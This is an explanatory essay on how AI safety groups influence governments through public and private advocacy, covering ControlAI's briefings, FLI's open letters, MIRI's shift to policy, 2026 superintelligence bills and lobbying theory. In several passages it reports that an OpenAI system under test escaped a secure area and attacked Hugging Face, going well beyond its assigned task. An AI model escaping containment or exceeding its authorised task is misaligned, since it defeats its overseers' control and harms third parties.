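# Public and private advocacy in AI safety: how the field has tried to influence government

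## What public and private advocacy mean

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many people in the field worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every area, because its makers might lose control of it. Governments can require tests of such systems, restrict them or ban them, so organisations in the field try to influence governments through public and private advocacy.

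Public advocacy, or the outside game, means trying to influence government through open letters, media, petitions, protest or elections. In 2025, for instance, members of the US Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recounts that the proposal failed after child-safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups mobilised against it.

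Private advocacy, or the inside game, means trying to move government through direct contact with legislators, officials or their staff. When OpenAI tried to change from a non-profit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, briefed their offices on what was at stake. Some writers use "inside game" more loosely. *Will AI safety become a mass movement*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, also applies the term to safety researchers who take jobs at AI companies. Their work counts as private advocacy only where it reaches legislators, officials or their staff.

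### Credibility, access and influence

An advocate's credibility depends on how far an audience sees them as competent, truthful and independent. Advocates whom a legislator has never met have little of it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she handled this as a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. She thought she lacked the authority to open by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, because she would then have had to prove it. Instead, she handed parliamentarians a 2023 public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Her private meetings thus drew on public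 advocacy. Some parliamentarians doubted the signatories' independence and replied that the chief executives were talking up AI to attract investment. She then pointed to the scientists and to employees who had risked millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

One group's credibility also affects other groups. Legislators and their staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that a single badly run meeting can keep others from getting a hearing.

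Access is the chance to be heard by someone who can act on a decision. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 150 UK parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. Its *Campaign Statement* adds that it presented a draft AI bill there. These are the group's own claims, but if accurate, they describe access at the highest level.

Influence is a change in what government does that would not have happened without the advocate. Access to government does not guarantee it. The UK still had no comprehensive AI law in the autumn of 2026, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A better candidate is SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill,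 but the group had influence only if California would otherwise have passed a weaker law, a later one or none.

### More than one dividing line

The words "public" and "private" bundle together several differences that often travel together and sometimes do not.

The obvious difference between public and private advocacy is visibility, though a single campaign can include both. In the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, Encode AI briefed officials privately and also filed an amicus brief, a submission to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology held its own briefings and helped to organise an open letter.

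Advocates also choose which branch of government to approach. A legislature has many members to approach, each with a small share of the power, whereas a few officials may be able to decide an issue in the executive branch. However, a later administration can reverse executive decisions. Transformer counts President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI among the successes of the inside game, but the Trump administration revoked it on taking office.

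Both public and private advocacy can be cooperative or confrontational in tone. An activist's hunger strike outside an AI company's office is public and confrontational, while a courteous letter from a peer to the Prime Minister can be public and cooperative. In a private meeting, an advocate can offer to help with whatever an official is working on, or give a blunt warning followed by a demand.

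Finally, requests differ in size, and both public and private advocacy can involve modest or sweeping ones. Private advocates may keep within the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without being thought extreme, because they need to stay welcome. But ControlAI's founder, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his group has shared a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence with congressional offices of both parties, which is a sweeping request made in private. SB 53 mainly required transparency, a more modest request, yet its supporters had to fight for it against open and sustained opposition from industry.

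These distinctions matter when comparing results. Suppose quiet lobbying for chip security succeeds and a street campaign for a global ban fails. The two efforts differ in visibility, tone and the size of the request, and the smaller request alone may explain why the lobbying succeeded where the campaign failed.

### ControlAI as a mixed case

ControlAI is an example of an organisation that is hard to classify as either a public or a private advocate. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and persuading them to take a stance. In the UK, the work begins privately, with staff writing to parliamentarians they have never met, following up persistently, and offering a briefing of about 45 minutes.

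At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to sign a short public statement. The statement cites the experts' warning about extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI then publishes the signatories' names. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers had signed by July 2026. Supporters can then speak in debates, sign letters or propose legislation. ControlAI also gives citizens a tool for writing to their representatives.

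ControlAI would count as a private advocate by its meetings and as a public one by its signatures and headlines, so it makes more sense to classify activities than organisations. Asking for signatures also affects whom the group can recruit. Several former ministers have signed, but serving ministers can hardly sign a statement that presses their own government.

### Where decisions happen

In the UK, ministers run departments and prepare most new laws, and the government controls most of the House of Commons' time. A backbencher is an MP who holds no government post and does not speak officially for an opposition party. Backbenchers can ask questions, propose amendments and introduce their own bills, but a bill without government support usually runs out of time.

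The Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Three days later, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). MPs often use bills of this kind to raise awareness and put pressure on the government, with little prospect of a new law, according to Mondaq. Sobel's bill was therefore unlikely to become law, but it had already worked as public advocacy inside Parliament to the extent that it drew a response from the government.

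A bill in the US Congress can fail at more stages. It goes first to a committee, which may never take it up. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If a bill reaches the Senate floor, a minority can block it by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. If both chambers pass the bill, the president may still veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote.

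In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin applies these numbers to the Congress elected in November 2026, in which he counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. If every Democrat backed an AI bill, its sponsors would need four Republican senators to end debate and eleven to override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation. The override would also require up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks the sponsors could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but could not override a veto unless they weakened the bill until it did little.

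### What the law lets a group do

US law limits advocacy groups according to their legal form. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may do only a little lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Charities that opt for a fixed limit on lobbying spending can use at most a quarter of it for "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. For these charities, tax law therefore restricts public lobbying more than private lobbying. The lobbying limits concern legislation, so publishing research or discussing regulations with an agency does not count toward them.

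A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, so long as election work is not its main activity. It need not name its donors publicly, but they cannot deduct their gifts. Many organisations therefore run a 501(c)(4) alongside a charity that can receive deductible gifts. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, has a separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

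A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its own funders. Any side can form a super PAC. For example, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with backers in the AI industry, began in 2025 with more than $100 million.

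### Why influence is hard to measure

Judging influence, as defined above, means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advocacy, which nobody can observe. This is especially hard when many people contributed to a success. SB 53 owes something to its co-sponsors, to State Senator Scott Wiener, and to Governor Gavin Newsom. Wiener wrote the bill and traded away a requirement for outside audits. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more ambitious SB 1047 in 2024, then convened the panel whose advice became the template for SB 53. 80,000 Hours, which recommends careers in advocacy, credits advocates with a "crucial role" but concedes that several groups may claim partial credit for the same result.

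Private advocacy also leaves few public records. The UK government publishes lists of ministers' meetings, but meetings with ordinary MPs, with special advisers (ministers' political aides) and through informal channels are not disclosed, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Outsiders therefore probably underestimate how much private advocacy takes place and overestimate how often it succeeds, since they hear about it largely from people with a success to report, whereas the failure of a public campaign is visible.

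The effects of events outside any advocate's control are even harder to separate out. ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for almost two years when Sobel introduced his bill. But in July 2026 an OpenAI system under test had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Miotti himself credits Coxon with waking up lawmakers around the world. The briefings may have determined which MPs were ready to act when the news broke, or those MPs might have acted without them.

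Political scientists have met the same problem in other fields. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguishes three approaches and finds shortcomings in all of them. Process-tracing follows the steps from a group's request to a decision, which is difficult when the important steps took place in private. In studies of attributed influence, researchers ask participants or observers who mattered, so the results measure reputation. Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what it got. Scholars have lately converged on this last approach, according to Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, but it gives high scores to groups that ask for little or that want what the government already intended. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) points out that researchers know little about how often groups get their way without lobbying,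 which is the baseline this comparison needs.

In an essay that the Stanford Social Innovation Review later quoted, Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt conclude that judging advocacy is "a form of trained judgment" and not a scientific method. That fairly describes the overall judgment of advocacy, but narrower questions do have answers, and different questions need different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
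|---|---|---|
| Documentary record | What did groups do, and when? | Private work that left no documents |
| Theory | How could an approach change a decision? | Whether it did |
| Case studies | What steps led from a request to a decision? | Whether the decision would have come anyway |
| Groups' own reports | What happened in meetings that outsiders did not see? | What the group left out |
| Records of money and access | Who spent money, and who met ministers? | What the money or the meeting achieved |
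| Surveys | What do voters, or people in the field, think? | Whether opinion changes policy |
| Experiments | Did a tactic change responses, compared with a control group? | Whether the effect holds for AI legislation |
| Historical comparison | How did earlier movements fare with similar tactics? | Whether AI resembles their cause closely enough |

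## How the field divided its effort, 2014 to 2026

### Experts addressing experts

The field addressed scientists before it addressed governments and voters. In 2014 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit. It held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, whose participants included the founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, Elon Musk and many of the academics who worked on AI risk. FLI admitted no journalists and let nobody share a participant's remarks without permission, to make discussion "candid and constructive", according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Policy had a small place in the programme.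 In the one session on law and ethics, the three main speakers were academics, and the organisers asked how better legislation could protect both the AI industry and consumers.

On 11 January the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The text, in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and contains no request to any government. People who would later disagree sharply about AI risk could all accept it, including Geoffrey Hinton; Yann LeCun, then head of AI research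 at Facebook; and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

FLI held the discussion in private and then publicised a conclusion that many of the participants had signed. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC and eleven other outlets. Neither the conference nor the letter was public or private advocacy, because neither was an attempt to influence government. The immediate result was money for research. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants four days after the letter came out. FLI, then still run by volunteers, was to administer the grants.

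Some of the money went to policy research. FLI's first grants programme allocated $7 million in 2015, according to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Its largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy research that Oxford and Cambridge planned to run together under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that advises US officials. FLI also held two more conferences for experts. The 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California was a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico, according to CSER (2017), and led to principles that leaders of AI companies endorsed. At the 2019 meeting, experts looked further ahead, to AI that could match people at most tasks, according to CSER.

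Few people in these years wrote down why they did not try to reach the wider public. FLI kept the press out of one meeting to encourage candour, but that does not explain why the field had no public campaign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, gave a fuller reason only in retrospect, in its 2024 strategy update. MIRI said it had aimed its outreach at technical audiences because they might do the necessary research, and that it had also thought a technical solution much more likely than an effective international agreement.

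Campaigners who took up public work in 2023 explained the field's earlier reluctance differently. They argued that most people had regarded AI risk as science fiction, so only work inside institutions could succeed, and that the field's technically minded members preferred such work anyway. They gave this account in hindsight and wanted the field to change course, so the objections they heard from colleagues in 2023 are better evidence of what people feared at the time. Some colleagues thought that AI companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers if others in the field attacked them. Others worried that inexperienced advocates would damage relationships in Washington.

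Later accounts also tend to overstate how much of the early work was private advocacy. In late 2025, Transformer described a movement that had worked mostly behind the scenes, and quoted a report by the research group Social Change Lab that called most advocacy "insider-focused". But writing for other researchers is not lobbying, and documents from 2015 to 2022 show a great deal of research and field-building and little direct contact with legislators, although some contact may have gone unrecorded.

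### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks FLI published a second open letter. The first had asked researchers to study safety, and this one asked AI companies to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed, according to the science magazine Nautilus. They thought the companies were in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly.

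The pause that the letter called for did not happen, and companies went on to build substantially more powerful systems, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. The organisers also lost some credibility at the start because several supposed signatories denied having signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. The request was also far from official thinking. According to the same report, the UK government published a white paper on the day the letter appeared, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI.

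In May the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction that ControlAI later presented to parliamentarians. It was a single sentence that proposed no policy or deadline. The three AI company heads who signed it had not paused training two months earlier. By leaving out any request, the Center for AI Safety obtained the signatures that gave the statement its authority, but the statement gave legislators who agreed with it no specific action to take.

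Think tanks tried to fill that gap. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at Oxford University, proposed linking pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper notes that earlier calls for a moratorium had not included such a link. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

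In October 2023 FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter calling for three US policies, including licensing, to address current and future harms. FLI had moved in seven months from making a demand of companies to proposing legislation to the US government.

### Organisations built to lobby or campaign

Several groups that mainly tried to influence governments also appeared in 2023. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May, two months after the release of GPT-4. Its volunteers protest and write to their representatives in support of a global pause. In the UK, Miotti's ControlAI first campaigned against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), then focused on seeking a ban on superintelligence.

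Three groups concentrated on Washington. The Center for AI Policy wrote a model bill that would have required developers of the most dangerous systems to get a government permit. The group ran out of money and closed in 2025. The Center for AI Safety set up its Action Fund to lobby there. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, became president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on a wider range of subjects, including chip exports and child protection.

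Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic assessments of defendants. In its October 2023 letter with FLI, Encode added catastrophic risk to its original concern with present harms. It later dropped "Justice" from its name and co-sponsored state bills on frontier AI.

| Organisation | Founded | Main channel | Main target | Request | Legal form |
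|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Research until 2023, then books, media and briefings | Policymakers and the public | An international halt to frontier AI development | 501(c)(3) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Research and expert meetings | Scientists and officials | More attention to extreme risks | Part of Cambridge University |
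| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Open letters, media and lobbying | Researchers at first, later governments | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | 501(c)(3) |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2018 | Research and advice | Governments and AI companies | No single demand; work on rules for frontier AI | University centre until 2021, now an independent non-profit |
| Encode | 2020 | Lobbying, coalitions and youth campaigns | State and federal legislators | Safety and transparency laws | US non-profit |
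| PauseAI | 2023 | Protests and letters to representatives | Governments and AI companies | A global pause | Dutch foundation, with a separate US 501(c)(3) |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Briefings, public statements and media | UK and US legislators | A ban on superintelligence | UK-based non-profit |
| Center for AI Policy (closed 2025) | 2023 | Lobbying | US Congress | Permits for the most dangerous systems | 501(c)(4) |
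| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | Lobbying | US Congress and state legislatures | Safety requirements and government testing | 501(c)(4) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Lobbying and media | US Congress | Regulation in the public interest | 501(c)(4) |

Five of the ten organisations were founded in 2023, which suggests that GPT-4 and the letters made advocacy look possible or urgent to people who had not tried it before. The date alone doesn't show which, and some of the founders may have planned their organisations before GPT-4 came out.

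### MIRI gives up on research as the main plan

MIRI recorded its reasons in more detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the group turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. It later spent years building a community of people concerned about risks from AI, then returned to mathematical and engineering research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

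Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced its change of strategy in January 2024. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about persuasion. Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

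Bourgon did not present these as more than signs of attention. He wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI's first choice was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field if they later decided to.

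One colleague at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a note to the announcement that research remained the institute's comparative advantage. This colleague wanted MIRI to make technical arguments to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies rather than philosophical arguments to the public, and expected little regulatory success within one to three years. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

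MIRI soon became firmer about its new priorities. The January announcement had said that policy and communications would "likely" come ahead of research. By April, MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called them "our new top priority". In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Public communication also suited MIRI's legal position. When a forum user called Roko asked in December 2024 what the institute was doing, a member of its communications team replied that its 501(c)(3) status limited its work in Washington. Those limits concern legislation, so MIRI was comparatively free to address the public. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

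### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories of the 2023 letter had asked companies for a six-month pause. The proposed prohibition had no end date, and the requirement for public buy-in gave the public a say in when it should end.

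FLI had also sought supporters beyond scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and said they included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent figures from the political left and right. The Center is an ally of FLI, but the range of names supports its description. More than 50,000 people had signed when the newsletter appeared, and FLI later counted over 134,000.

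The statement is too short to explain why FLI was now asking for more. No company had paused after the 2023 letter, and models had become much more capable, so FLI may have concluded that appeals to companies did not work, though this is an inference from the sequence of events. In March 2026 a broad coalition issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI lists among its open letters. The coalition objected to AI replacing people in ever more roles and to power being concentrated in unaccountable institutions, issues that concern far more voters than an abstract risk of extinction does.

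Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who favoured this wider appeal and had worked on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He complained that some people in AI safety still saw certain AI companies as the "good guys". But the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in September 2025 that a mass movement would take up simplistic or misguided proposals and confuse the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who had moved to AI safety, said that safety researchers and other critics of AI could hardly agree on the facts about some subjects, such as the water use of data centres.

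### Laboratory employees ask for a way to slow down

The strongest public requests of 2026 came from employees of AI companies. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a letter to the US government instead, called "Pacing the Frontier".

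The signatories asked it to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that the leading companies believed they might soon automate AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also argued that no company or country would slow down alone, because each was under pressure from its competitors, and that the means to coordinate a slowdown did not yet exist.

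The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 a day later. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

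*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. It found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the open letter. Some employees who did not sign may have disagreed with it, but many may never have been invited, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

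A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a second company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter gives the automation of research as its reason and does not mention the attack. Anthropic cited its own study of AI systems improving themselves when it endorsed the letter. The attack may still have brought in more signatures, and it certainly made the subject more newsworthy.

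Much of the letter's support came from its careful wording. Mowshowitz points out that the organisers asked for preparation and left open whether anyone should slow down now. They also wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had used "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. This let people with incompatible views sign the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted this disagreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he did not favour stopping.

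Soares, by then a prominent critic of the companies, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, so readers could assume the milder meaning when signatories meant the graver one. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have lost signatures. The capability that the employees wanted governments to develop resembled the "off switch" that MIRI, one of the field's most pessimistic organisations, had described in January 2024 as its second choice. OpenAI and Anthropic would now endorse such a request.

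### Amodei's call and the replies

Amodei's position had changed a lot by September. In a January 2026 essay he had criticised AI "doomerism", which he thought often used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But he already believed that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, and complained that AI was advancing much faster than they could act.

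Politicians made the next public request. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing development. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators had already passed the laws that advocates sought from them, and were now publicly pressing the companies to act.

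Later that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which was speeding up progress, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown agents going well beyond their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

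His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while restricting China's access to advanced chips.

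Amodei also wanted legislation, but thought it would take too long to be the only safeguard. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

Critics suspected other motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed a marketing ploy before Anthropic's expected IPO as one possible reading, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. A slowdown might well suit companies that were already ahead and needed to cut costs. But these explanations rest on what the companies stood to gain, which does not show that their stated reasons were false. The promise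 to admit evaluators is easier to judge, because outsiders can check whether the companies keep it.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government, the two that mattered most, accepted the call for a slowdown. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Trump and several chief executives, including Amodei and Altman, signed an accord on AI in September, but it was voluntary, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. Nautilus reported in November that both governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

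By early December, Amodei had published a second, more specific essay containing principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles covered audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

Other advocates asked for much more. In October, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce only chips that run existing ones, Nautilus reported. The same month, Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

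In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign with a seven-figure budget to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The group's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, agreed with Amodei that legislators work slowly, but concluded that development should stop first so that Congress would have time to write good laws.

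## Theories of how each approach influences government

By late 2026 some advocates were drafting principles for legislation while others were threatening politicians with organised opposition. Political scientists had studied the choice between these approaches for decades, mostly among business lobbies and established pressure groups in Washington. One of their models explains private lobbying as practical help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyists, and another explains public campaigns as a way to show legislators how much voters care about an issue.

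### Private lobbying as help for allies

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists do not usually trade campaign money for votes or talk legislators into changing their minds. Interest groups give most to legislators who already agree with them, whereas someone buying votes would spend the money on those who might go either way. The sums are also small. In one study they discuss, farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 during the debate on a major farm bill in 1985. Lobbyists spend most of their time with allies too, and allies do not need persuading. Undecided legislators can get enough information to cast a vote from colleagues, party leaders and the White House.

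Hall and Deardorff instead start from legislators' limited time. A legislator cares about many issues but has a small staff, and influencing policy on any one issue takes work, such as writing amendments and building coalitions. A lobbyist works on only a few issues and knows them better, and so can give an ally policy analysis, labour such as speechwriting, and political intelligence such as a count of likely votes. This help lets the office do more to advance the legislator's opinions without changing them.

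The mathematics comes from the economics of consumer choice. A legislator divides a limited budget of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else, and the lobbyist enlarges that budget. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI. A group then does 10 hours of AI work for it, such as writing a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway. If the office still wants a tenth of the total effort to go to AI, that is now 11 hours out of 110. Since the group has supplied 10, the office does one hour itself and moves its other nine to different issues, so the total effort on AI rises by only one hour. If the office had already been spending half its time on AI, the same help would have added five hours.

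A group can achieve more by tying its work to the legislator's own effort, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. If the office keeps spending its original 10 hours on AI and the group matches each one, AI gets 20 hours. The office may even drop other work to take up the offer, as when a legislator likes a lobbyist's idea for an amendment and tells an assistant to start on it at once. Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant describes lobbying better than a simple gift does, because a legislator has things a lobbyist cannot supply, including a vote and influence with colleagues.

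"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) implies that lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who chair a committee or control the legislative timetable. They should leave opponents alone and rarely approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the lobbyists' help. Groups with no money for elections and no mass membership, such as small non-profits, should still get access if their research is useful.

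Some work by AI safety groups fits this description closely. ControlAI drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced, and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 with Scott Wiener, who had already tried to pass a stricter law. ControlAI's briefings for parliamentarians it has never met fit less well. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Few of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed were about to vote on superintelligence. But Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators know which side they are on, and many of these parliamentarians had probably never thought about the subject. A briefing may reveal that some of them are allies, which neither they nor ControlAI knew before.

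Researchers still use the theory. Serlin and You (2026) apply it to trade policy, where most accounts either describe lobbying as an exchange of favours or don't clearly explain how it works. Hall and Miler extended the theory to government agencies, arguing that lobbyists make it easier for sympathetic legislators to challenge an agency's decisions, and that these challenges warn the agency of possible investigations or sanctions. A group can thus put pressure on the executive branch by helping a legislator.

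### Public campaigns as signals

Kollman (1998) argued in *Outside Lobbying* that interest groups appeal to the public partly to demonstrate popular support. He interviewed more than ninety group leaders and policymakers, and gave this motive more weight than earlier scholars, who thought groups made such appeals mainly for internal reasons, such as recruiting members. In his view, groups can use a campaign both to show legislators that voters care about an issue and to make more voters care. His earlier study of more than 60 groups had found that those whose positions matched public opinion generally did more public lobbying. This pattern makes sense if campaigns reveal support, since unpopular groups have little support to show.

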